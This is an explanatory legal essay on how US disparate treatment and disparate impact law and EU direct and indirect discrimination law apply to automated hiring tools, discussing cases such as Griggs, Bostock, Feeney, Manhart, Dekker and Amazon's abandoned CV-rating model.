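# Disparate treatment and disparate impact in automated employee selection under US and EU law

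## What are the two kinds of discrimination, and how do hiring tools select people?

US and EU law recognise two kinds of discrimination against job applicants. The first is treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age, religion or disability that the law forbids employers to discriminate on. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the nearest EU concept is direct discrimination. A shop that refuses to interview women commits disparate treatment. The second is applying the same rule to everyone when the rule falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and EU law has a similar but not identical concept called indirect discrimination. For example, a shop that requires its bookkeepers to be 180 centimetres tall excludes far more women than men, although height has no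 bearing on bookkeeping.

Legislators and judges developed these concepts for human managers and written rules. Employers now use screening tools for much of the selection. These tools are software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects applicants. Which concept, if any, applies to a tool depends a good deal on how the tool selects people.

### One vacancy, from advertisement to offer

Suppose a retail chain needs store managers. It has reasons to automate hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), cites counts of more than 100 candidates for the average job posting and more than 250 AI products for personnel departments.

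Software influences hiring before anyone applies. A language model may draft the job description, and an advertising platform's delivery system selects who sees the advertisement. Job sites also rank vacancies for job seekers and job seekers for recruiters. People who never see the advertisement don't apply, so the hiring records don't include them.

Once applications arrive, a parser turns each CV into fields such as employers, dates, degrees, skills and languages. A ranking system compares those fields with the job description. It uses simple matching to exclude candidates who lack a requirement, such as a driving licence, and may use a trained model to rank the rest. The recruiter typically starts at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom.

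The chain might then send the better-ranked candidates an automated interview or test. In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant records answers to fixed questions, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. Some vendors, the companies that supply such tools, offer games instead. Their models either estimate particular skills from how a candidate plays or check how closely the candidate plays like current employees. Chatbots ask basic screening questions and book interviews.

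People usually conduct the final interviews and decide on the offer, though employers also use software at this stage to check backgrounds and estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. A human decision at this point doesn't help the applicants whom the software removed earlier. After hiring, the chain rates its managers, promotes some and loses others, and Fabris and colleagues stress that developers use these records to build the next round of hiring tools.

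### How a model learns whom to prefer

Many of these tools rest on supervised learning, in which a developer fits a prediction rule to past cases. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, set out the general method. Each past case pairs some inputs, the facts that the model may use, with a target variable, the outcome that it has to predict. For the retail chain the inputs might be years of experience, degrees and gaps between jobs, and the target variable might be whether recruiters hired the person. Training searches a family of possible rules for the rule *h* with the smallest average error over the *n* past cases:

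$$\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*x* stands for an applicant's inputs, *y* for the recorded outcome, and the loss *ℓ* grows as the prediction moves away from that outcome. For a new applicant, the rule returns a score, often an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Someone must then decide how to use the scores. They might set a cut-off, such as 0.6, and reject applicants who score below it, or they might interview the fifty highest scorers, in which case an applicant's chances depend on who else applied.

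Much of the harm that hiring tools cause comes from the choice of target variable. No company has a record of who would make a good store manager, so developers use something that the company did record. Kirat and colleagues give a parallel from criminal justice, where models meant to predict crime instead predict arrests, which vary with neighbourhood and race for reasons other than crime. In hiring, one substitute is past hiring decisions. A model trained on these learns to imitate recruiters, and in field experiments reviewed by Fabris and colleagues, recruiters contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. Performance ratings are more closely related to the work, but supervisors' stereotypes can lower the ratings of women and Black employees, and ratings exist only for people the company hired. Kirat and colleagues point out that more data can correct a sample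 that under-represents some group, but not a target that measures the wrong thing.

Deleting the fields for sex and race may not prevent discrimination, because the remaining data can contain proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied to the chain in the past, and that recruiters hired 300 of the men and 150 of the women. Among the applicants, 50 men and 400 women had taken a career break. The recruiters ignored these breaks and hired 30% of men and 15% of women whether or not they had taken one.

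A developer then removes the sex field and trains a model on career breaks alone. Of the 450 people with a break, 75 got the job (15 men and 60 women), or 17%. Of the 1,550 without one, 375 did, or 24%. The model therefore gives a score of 0.17 to anyone with a break and 0.24 to everyone else. With a cut-off of 0.20, the tool rejects 400 women and 50 men. The break had no bearing on ability or on the old decisions. It helps predict who was hired only because it is correlated with sex, which the recruiters had been reacting to.

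Real job applications contain many details that can reveal protected characteristics. Fabris and colleagues mention names and spoken languages in CVs, which can reveal a migration background, and voice and appearance in video interviews, which can reveal gender. Distance from the workplace may also indicate race, because past discrimination shaped where people of different races live. In a model with hundreds of inputs, it is possible that no single input looks suspicious.

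A large language model can screen applicants without any data on the employer's past hires. Its developer trained it on a huge body of general text and then trained it further to follow instructions. Someone writes an instruction, adds the job description and a CV, and asks for a mark out of ten or a shortlist. What counts as a good candidate then depends on the wording of the instruction and on whatever associations between people and jobs the model learned in training. Nobody has fitted the marks to an outcome at this employer. The model therefore doesn't learn from the retail chain's own history of prejudice unless the chain trains it further on its records, but the chain also has no evidence from its own stores that a high mark goes with good management. The model also reads the whole CV, including the name unless someone removes it first. Since many employers can rent the same model,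 an applicant who gets a low mark at one company may well get a low mark at the next.

### The American statutes

Three federal statutes matter most for hiring. The broadest, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, covers employers with fifteen or more employees. Its central ban, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 2000e–2*, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Refusing to hire on these grounds is the core of disparate treatment. A second clause forbids employers to classify employees or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities on the same grounds. A narrow exception, which Congress did not extend to race or colour, covers jobs in which religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification that the business reasonably needs.

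The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over. Its main provision, *Title 29 § 623* of the U.S. Code, applies the Title VII formula to age and permits distinctions based on "reasonable factors other than age". In 1972 Congress added applicants to the classification clause of Title VII, but the matching clause on age still mentions only employees, so it is open to dispute whether an applicant rejected by a screening tool can bring a disparate impact claim about age.

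The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 has its own rules. Under *Title 42 § 12112* of the U.S. Code, discrimination includes using tests or criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the provision refers to "an individual", one person can object to a test without statistics about a group. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, short of undue hardship, and must choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill in question rather than a sensory, manual or speech impairment. A video interview that marks down a stammer, for a job that requires little talking, conflicts with this rule.

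The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces these statutes against private employers. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. *Title VII of The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended*, reprinted by J. J. Keller, empowers the Commission to act to prevent unlawful practices. A person who feels wronged files a charge with the Commission, which notifies the employer. The Commission also issues guidelines on how it interprets the law, and one set helped decide the case that established disparate impact.

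### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. According to the Supreme Court's 1971 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the company openly discriminated until July 1965. It employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, and even the best-paid job there paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four departments reserved for whites.

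In 1965 the company dropped that policy and began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work anywhere but Labor. From September, existing employees without a diploma could move to the better departments by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

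Neither condition mentioned race. But the 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Court accepted these figures even though none of them described Duke Power's own workforce.

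The court of appeals had found no discriminatory purpose and had let the conditions stand. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Chief Justice Burger, writing for them, accepted that the company might have meant well, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training, but held that good intentions were not a defense. Title VII, he wrote, also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The employer had to show that its requirements related to the job, and Duke Power had no evidence that they did. It had adopted them without meaningful study, on a general belief that they would improve the quality of the workforce. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests continued to do the work satisfactorily. An employer that buys an off-the-shelf scoring tool and never checks it against the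 job is in much the same position.

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first identify "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". Statistics and case law determine how large the gap must be. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer that shows this still loses if the applicant identifies a suitable alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. Under the U.S. Code, business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination. These provisions remain law, although the Justice Department declared the EEOC's way of enforcing them unlawful in June 2026, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*.

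### The European directives

The idea soon reached Europe. Kirat and colleagues write that British politicians learned of *Griggs* on a visit to the United States and included the concept of indirect discrimination in the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 and then the Race Relations Act of 1976. In February 1976 the European Community adopted its own ban on sex discrimination in employment.

That law became known as the Equal Treatment Directive, and Gender Equalities at 50's *Sex discrimination* still uses the name. It invites confusion, because several directives share the phrase "equal treatment" in their titles:

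- Sex, until 2009: the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 76/207/EEC* (1976) banned discrimination "either directly or indirectly" and defined neither word.
- Sex, today: the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) replaced it, with full definitions. The repeal took effect on 15 August 2009.
- Racial or ethnic origin: the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000).
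- Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation: the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000). This is the "framework equal treatment Directive" of Eurofound's *New framework equal treatment Directive examined* and the law behind the European Commission's *Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC)* page.

The three directives now in force cover public and private employers and expressly extend to selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so they apply to screening tools. Their definitions are nearly identical. Direct discrimination occurs where an employer, on a protected ground, treats one person less favourably than it treats, has treated or "would" treat someone else whose situation is comparable. The word "would" allows a comparison with a hypothetical candidate. The definition does not refer to the employer's purpose.

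Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put members of a protected group "at a particular disadvantage" compared with others. The employer has a defence, called objective justification, if it proves that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Direct discrimination has no such general defence, but Member States may make an exception for the rare job in which a protected characteristic is a genuine and determining requirement. Directive 2000/78 also lets them permit direct discrimination by age if it serves a legitimate aim proportionately. The same directive requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants. Neither directive of 2000 covers differences of treatment based on nationality.

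A directive is addressed to the Member States, not to employers. Each state had to write the directive's rules into national law by a deadline (July 2003 for race, August 2008 for the current directive on sex) or make sure that unions and employers put them in place by agreement. A rejected applicant in Lyon therefore sues under French law in a French court, which can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the directive behind the French rule means. The directives set minimum standards, and a state may protect applicants more strongly, so the law in France may differ from the law in Poland.

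The two legal systems differ most sharply over intent:

| Concept | What the claimant must show | Does intent matter? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | Yes: the characteristic must have motivated the decision, though hostility is unnecessary | Genuine occupational qualification; never for race or colour |
| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice that causes a disparity between groups | No | Business necessity, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative; for age, a reasonable factor other than age |
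| Direct discrimination (EU) | Less favourable treatment on a protected ground, in a comparable situation | No | Genuine and determining occupational requirement; wider justification for age |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule or practice that would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage | No | Objective justification: legitimate aim, appropriate and necessary means |

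## When does a screening tool commit disparate treatment under US law?

Title VII forbids an employer to reject an applicant "because of" race, sex or another protected characteristic. In disparate treatment cases, courts read the statute to require that the characteristic caused the rejection and that the employer relied on it intentionally. Both requirements are met when a manager rejects a woman for being a woman. With a screening tool, the first can be met without the second, because an applicant's sex may lower her score even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

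### Cause

The leading account of causation is the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), in which three employers had fired employees for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, read "because of" as but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would have been different without the cause. To test for this, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes, as when two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. An employer therefore can't avoid liability by pointing to another factor that also contributed. If it fires women who support the Yankees but keeps men who do, it fires those women because of sex, even if it keeps other women.

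The comparison concerns individuals rather than groups. In another of Gorsuch's examples, an employer fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has treated men and women about equally as groups, but both firings are illegal. By the same reasoning, equal overall pass rates do not excuse a vendor if a woman's own score fell because of her sex.

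For a tool with sex among its inputs, the test takes a simple form. Let *s* be the score, *x* the applicant's other details and *t* the cut-off. Sex is a but-for cause of a woman's rejection when

$$s(x,\text{woman}) < t \le s(x,\text{man})$$

Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and the model deducts 0.05 from every woman's score. A woman who scores 0.57 would have scored 0.62 as a man, so she failed because of her sex. A woman who scores 0.40 would have failed either way.

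In 1991, Congress gave Title VII claimants a second way to prove disparate treatment, which may help the woman with 0.40. She need only show that sex was "a motivating factor" in the practice, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, a court can order it to stop the practice and pay her lawyers' fees, but not to hire or compensate her. Congress did not add this option to the age statute, and in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the Supreme Court held that age claimants must prove but-for causation.

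### Intention

An employer can discriminate intentionally without any hostility. Gorsuch wrote that someone who burns down a neighbour's house to improve the view commits arson, and that an employer that deliberately applies a rule based on sex commits sex discrimination, whatever it hopes to achieve. An employer can also discriminate intentionally without knowing which applicants have the protected trait. Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII even if it never learns which of them are Black and which are Catholic. The same is true of an employer that hides the race column from its recruiters but knows that the score depends on it.

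An employer can know that a neutral rule will hurt one group without intending to discriminate against that group. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on an exam for a job with the Massachusetts Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, because state law put every qualified veteran ahead of every other candidate. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the law, with two justices dissenting. The majority accepted that legislators could foresee the harm to women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney sued under the Constitution rather than Title VII, but US lawyers use the same distinction in disparate treatment cases, and it is the main obstacle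 for applicants who challenge machine-learning screening tools.

### Proof

Employers rarely admit that they discriminated, so applicants usually depend on circumstantial evidence. Courts assess this evidence using the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant first shows that she applied for an open position, was qualified for it and was rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then states a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext. The burden of persuading the court that the employer discriminated stays with her throughout.

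Some courts used to require more evidence from plaintiffs who belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had sought a management post at Ohio's juvenile corrections agency. The agency chose a lesbian woman, demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim at the first step because she had not shown "background circumstances", such as statistics, suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. All nine justices held that Title VII protects "any individual" on the same terms. They sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated. After *Ames*, a white man who claims that a screening tool marked him down for his race or sex faces the same standard of proof as a Black woman who makes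 that claim. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), reads the opinion as taking a "colorblind" view of equal protection, which has consequences for employers that adjust scores to help a disadvantaged group.

Justice Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, criticized the three-step framework itself. He argued that requiring an applicant to show that the employer's reason was a pretext demands more proof than the 1991 provision, under which she can win even if the stated reason was one of the real reasons. In October 2026, the Court declined another request to revisit the framework, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

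A further weakness of the three steps is that an employer using a screening tool can cite the applicant's low score as its reason. An applicant usually proves pretext by showing that the employer's reason is false, but this one may be true, and her complaint is about how the tool produced the score. She will often do better with direct evidence from the tool, such as a line of code that names the protected trait, and then she doesn't need the three steps.

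### A coded age limit

In May 2022, the EEOC sued three companies that traded as iTutorGroup and hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and it rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive describes how one applicant tested whether her age was the but-for cause of her rejection. She applied with her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later, she sent the same details with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

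If the allegations are true, this is disparate treatment by the employer, because someone at the company chose the age limits and the software applied them. The two limits also discriminated by sex, since a woman of 57 would fail the screen and a man of the same age would pass.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on them. The settlement forbids the company to ask applicants for their birth dates. It must also invite the people it allegedly rejected for their age to interviews if it ever hires in the United States again. Lawyers often cite this as the first American case about AI in hiring, but nothing in the allegations involves a model that learned anything.

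### A protected characteristic among the inputs

A developer might give a model each applicant's sex because doing so improves its predictions. Training then determines how much weight sex gets, and the developer may not know in advance whether the model will favour men or women. The employer's natural defence is that the pattern in the data is real.

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) held that even a true generalisation about a class does not justify treating an individual as if it applied to her. The department made women pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than comparable men because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. Both sides accepted that generalisation, but Justice Stevens pointed out that many women die before the average man does. The Court also rejected the argument that women as a group received full value for their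 contributions. The higher cost of women's pensions was no defence either, because Congress had not written a cost defence into Title VII.

His reasoning applies beyond pensions. He wrote that an employer may not use the classifications that Title VII forbids to predict a person's risks, just as it may not use them to predict how well that person will perform. A hiring model predicts individual performance, so a developer who adds a sex field to improve its accuracy repeats the department's mistake. Whoever decided to include the field acts because of sex, and so does any employer that knowingly uses a model containing it. If a vendor added the field without telling anyone, it is harder to say that the employer intended to use sex in its hiring decisions.

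Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that using a protected characteristic as a model input is disparate treatment even if it doesn't change the results, because classifying people by that characteristic is itself the wrong. They added that in a model with many inputs, this one is often redundant because proxies already carry the same information. A rejected applicant whose score would have been identical without it may therefore have a complaint about the classification itself but no way to show that it caused her rejection.

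### A proxy chosen in order to exclude

Suppose the head of the retail chain hiring store managers wants to hire fewer women and has read that women take more career breaks, so the chain sets its software to reject anyone who has taken one. In the earlier hypothetical applicant pool, this removes 400 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men.

Changing only the applicant's sex gives a misleading answer here, because the software would also have rejected a man with a career break. Sex made the difference earlier, when the chain chose the rule. The chain would not have adopted it if women had not been the ones who take breaks. *Feeney* leaves room for this case, since the majority said that courts should treat a classification that is neutral on its face but an obvious pretext for discrimination like an open one. The head of the chain acted because of sex, and the software carried out a sex-based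 plan. The 50 men have a weaker claim, since the chain didn't reject them because of their own sex.

Barocas and Selbst used the term "masking" for hiding intentional discrimination behind a model, which they thought clearly counted as disparate treatment. It is hard to prove because a developer who wants to exclude a group can choose among hundreds of inputs, or pick a target variable that disadvantages the group, such as uninterrupted tenure, and give a plausible reason for each choice. Without direct evidence of intent, such as an email, an applicant has to persuade the court that the reason is false.

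Courts don't infer such a plan from overlap alone. In the Fifth Circuit's *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (2026), a company that granted car-repair franchises only to Christians had turned down a man who was Jewish by ancestry and religion. He sued under a different statute, which covers racial but not religious discrimination. The judges said that evidence that the Christians-only policy was a "façade" for excluding ethnic Jews would have sent the claim to a jury. They found none, and the company's franchisees included at least two ethnic Jews who professed Christianity.

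### A proxy that the model found by itself

Now suppose that nobody at the retail chain has any view about career breaks, and that the model learned from past hiring decisions to give applicants with breaks lower scores. The tool screens out the same 400 women and 50 men, but nobody chose career breaks as a criterion in order to exclude women.

The best-known real example, which no court considered, is in Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). From 2014, Amazon engineers built models that gave job applicants between one and five stars. They trained the models on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The models learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured",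 which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not rule out that others would take their place, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The signals that the Amazon model picked up differ legally, although people usually discuss them as a single case of learned proxies. If the chess captain were a man with the same achievement, the word "women's" would disappear from his CV and his score would rise. Penalising that word comes close to using sex itself, and it fits the formula in *Bostock* of penalising someone for attributes that the employer would tolerate in the other sex. The verbs are more like the career break. Changing only the applicant's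 sex leaves the score the same, because a man who avoids the word "executed" is penalised as much as a woman who does.

In *Bostock*, the justices held the employee's attraction to men fixed and changed only the employee's sex. The same comparison for a screening tool holds the CV fixed, even if a male version of the applicant would probably have written a different one. If courts also changed everything that tends to go with sex, nearly any rule with unequal results would count as disparate treatment, leaving little for the separate doctrine of disparate impact to cover.

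Amazon's engineers did not intend to penalise women's clubs and apparently did not know that the models were doing so. Until they found out, no person was acting because of sex. If Amazon had then knowingly kept the penalty for "women's", it would have chosen to apply a rule that depends on sex, much as the pension department did. But it could have knowingly kept the preference for certain verbs because they seemed to predict good engineers. In that case it could have argued that it acted in spite of the effect on women, and *Feeney* would have supported that argument.

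### A language model that reacts to the name

An employer asks a language model to score a CV out of ten. The CV gets an eight under one name and a six under another name that is more common among Black Americans. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on models and on human recruiters. These experiments look close to ideal for testing causation, since they change one thing and check whether the outcome changes.

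Swapping the name on a CV once is weak proof that a model treats applicants differently because of race. The model may score the same CV differently on two occasions, so an investigator has to repeat the comparison until chance is an unlikely explanation. A name can also suggest social class, age or religion, so a fair test needs many names that differ in race and match as closely as possible in everything else. If a gap in scores remains, it is reasonable to say that apparent race caused it.

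It is much harder to identify the person who relied on race. The employer asked for a score and mentioned no trait. The developer trained the model on general text for thousands of purposes and may have tried to stop it from reacting to names in this way. The employer in Gorsuch's tick-box example knows its own rule but not the applicant's race, whereas this employer sees the applicant's name but doesn't know that it affects the score.

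An employer that asks the model to prefer "digital natives" in the hope of getting younger staff has chosen a proxy for age in order to exclude older applicants. If an employer has seen reliable evidence of a racial gap in its own tool and keeps giving the tool names that it could easily remove, a court could infer that the employer accepts the use of race. That inference is stronger than in *Feeney*, because the name affects the score as a signal of race, whereas veteran status mattered for its own sake. The Supreme Court has not settled this question.

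Causation and human choice thus come apart in the last two designs:

| Design | Would changing the trait alone change the result? | Who acted "because of" the trait? | Disparate treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded age limit | Yes | The employer that set the limit | Yes |
| Protected characteristic as an input | Yes, for applicants near the cut-off | Whoever included it, and an employer that knowingly uses it | Yes, however accurate the model |
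| Proxy chosen in order to exclude | Usually not, once the rule exists | Whoever chose the rule | Yes, if the applicant can prove the purpose |
| Proxy that the model found | Usually not, but yes for words such as "women's" | At first nobody; arguably an employer that knowingly keeps a sex-based signal | Doubtful without such knowledge |
| Language model that reacts to names | Yes, if repeated swaps confirm the gap | Nobody by design; arguably an employer that knows and continues | Unsettled |

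### Can a model discriminate intentionally?

Most later writers start from Barocas and Selbst's argument that disparate treatment covers open use of a protected characteristic and masking, but misses most of the harm from data mining. They attributed that harm to biased records and poor target variables rather than to anyone's intention. Their account fits the precedents well. The Supreme Court has repeatedly treated intention as a requirement separate from causation, and a federal judge in California dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor of screening software. Their account is weakest once an employer has learned what its model does, because people then choose to keep using it and have reasons for that choice.

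Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) shared the doubt about intention. Kim called the problem "classification bias" and relied on Title VII's second clause, which covers classifying employees and applicants. The wording suits these models because they sort applicants into classes, but courts already treat that clause as the source of disparate impact. An applicant who follows Kim can therefore avoid proving discriminatory intent, but has to argue about group outcomes and business justifications. The applicant also gives up the near-absolute ban on disparate treatment that protected the women in *Manhart*.

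Stephanie Bornstein argued in *Antidiscriminatory Algorithms* (2018) that an employer can commit disparate treatment by relying on an algorithm that reproduces stereotypes, because Title VII forbids employers to act on them. Some case law on human bias supports her. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that an evaluation distorted by race can be disparate treatment even if the supervisor was unaware of the stereotyping, which implies that disparate treatment doesn't require awareness.

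The analogy to *Kodak* is incomplete because the biased judgement there was made by a human employee for whose acts the company was liable, and a model is not legally an employee or an agent. It is also hard to base liability on the recruiters whose past decisions trained the model. An employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences an unbiased colleague's decision, but under *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which concerned a similarly worded statute on military service, the supervisor must intend that someone suffer an adverse decision. Recruiters who rejected women in 2015 had no intention towards an applicant in 2026.

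In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more exactly. A model engages in it when an input is useful to the model at least partly because that input correlates with a protected characteristic. The retail chain's model can be tested for this by adding applicants' sex as an input. Because the chain's recruiters had ignored career breaks, a break then adds nothing to the prediction. The break was useful only because it correlates with sex, and in that sense the model marks people down because a break suggests that they are women.

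This answers the claim that learned proxies are coincidences, but it does not show intention. Prince and Schwarcz did not claim that it did; they saw proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact. Training selects inputs that reduce prediction error, and it would drop the career break if something else predicted the old decisions better. Selecting inputs for what they do could be called a kind of purpose, but it is closer to that of the legislature in *Feeney* than to that of an employer that wants to exclude women. Under current case law, the better view is that a model can supply the causal part of disparate treatment, but the intention has to come from a person.

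That leaves innocent mistakes to disparate impact, a doctrine the Justice Department now wants to narrow. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) advised the EEOC that the doctrine covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". If courts accepted that reading, an employer that adopted something like Amazon's model in good faith, and never looked at how it worked, would probably escape both kinds of claim.

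## When does a screening tool discriminate directly under EU law?

In the EU, an employer that adopted a model like Amazon's in good faith could still be liable for direct discrimination, because the test does not require intent. A rejected applicant has to establish less favourable treatment, a comparable situation and a link to a protected characteristic.

### The elements

Less favourable treatment is usually easy to show. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, expect it to take the form of a lower score and its consequences. Having a human make the final decision may not help the employer. In December 2025 the CJEU ruled on a Danish housing law. Its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), explains that an increased risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment. By analogy,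 a tool that puts an applicant at the bottom of a list harms her by reducing her chance of an interview, even if recruiters sometimes read the whole list.

People who apply for the same vacancy are normally in a comparable situation, but the link to the protected characteristic is harder to establish. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and their co-authors, who draw on British as well as EU cases, conclude that the characteristic must have significantly influenced the outcome. It need not be the only reason or even the main one. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that she was dismissed because of the break-up and that her sex was only part of the background. Similarly, a model that could infer an applicant's sex from her CV discriminates directly only if it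 uses that information.

Direct discrimination under EU law does not require intent to discriminate. In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job as an instructor at a Dutch training centre and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not reimburse her benefits during maternity leave. The centre's motive was financial, but in *Dekker* (1990) the CJEU held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. It made no difference that no men had applied, and she did not have to prove that the employer was at fault.

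A case can even succeed without a known victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian company that fitted garage doors had said publicly that it could not employ immigrants. An equality body brought the case without identifying anyone the company had rejected. *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law, reports that the statement itself was direct discrimination in recruitment. The same would apply to an employer that announced that its software filters out immigrants.

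### A short list of exceptions

Once a court has classified a practice as direct discrimination, the employer can rely only on a few exceptions, chiefly the one for genuine occupational requirements. In *Wolf* (2010), for instance, the CJEU accepted a maximum age of 30 for recruits to a German fire service, on evidence that few people over 45 are fit enough to fight fires. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) cites the *Bougnaoui* judgment for the rule that customers' preferences do not qualify, and applies that rule to a model trained on sales figures. If clients prefer to buy from men, the model may learn to predict who is a man, and the employer cannot use the clients' preference as a defence.

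The wider exception for age requires a legitimate aim. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the CJEU held that this must be a public-interest aim, such as an employment or training policy, rather than an employer's wish to cut costs or become more competitive. A company therefore can't rely on the exception if it rejects older applicants because it expects them to be expensive.

Narrower exceptions cover religious organisations, public safety and positive action, among other things. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, reads the positive action exception restrictively. There is no exception for predictive accuracy. In *Test-Achats* (2011), an insurance case, the CJEU rejected the use of sex to set premiums even though sex helps predict claims. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result about pensions in *Manhart*.

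In *Kalliri* (2017), by contrast, the CJEU treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for entry to the Greek police school as indirect discrimination, because the rule excluded far more women than men but did not mention sex. Greece could therefore try to justify it, which it could not have done in the same way for a rule that explicitly excluded women. Whether a screening tool discriminates directly or indirectly often decides the case, so applicants have good reason to argue for the first classification and employers for the second.

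### Criteria that do not mention the characteristic

Under *Dekker*, an employer can discriminate directly by using a criterion that doesn't name a protected characteristic, if the two are inseparable. Only women can be pregnant, so everyone who loses a job because of pregnancy is a woman, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) traces how the CJEU has extended this idea.

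In *Maruko* (2008), a German pension scheme paid survivors' pensions only to spouses. Same-sex couples could then register a partnership but not marry, so the rule excluded every same-sex partner. The CJEU held that this was direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation if German law put registered partners in a situation comparable to that of spouses.

The CJEU went further in *Hay* (2013), where a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Some of the employees who missed out were heterosexual, since civil partnerships were also open to heterosexual couples. The court still found direct discrimination, because only heterosexual employees could qualify by marrying.

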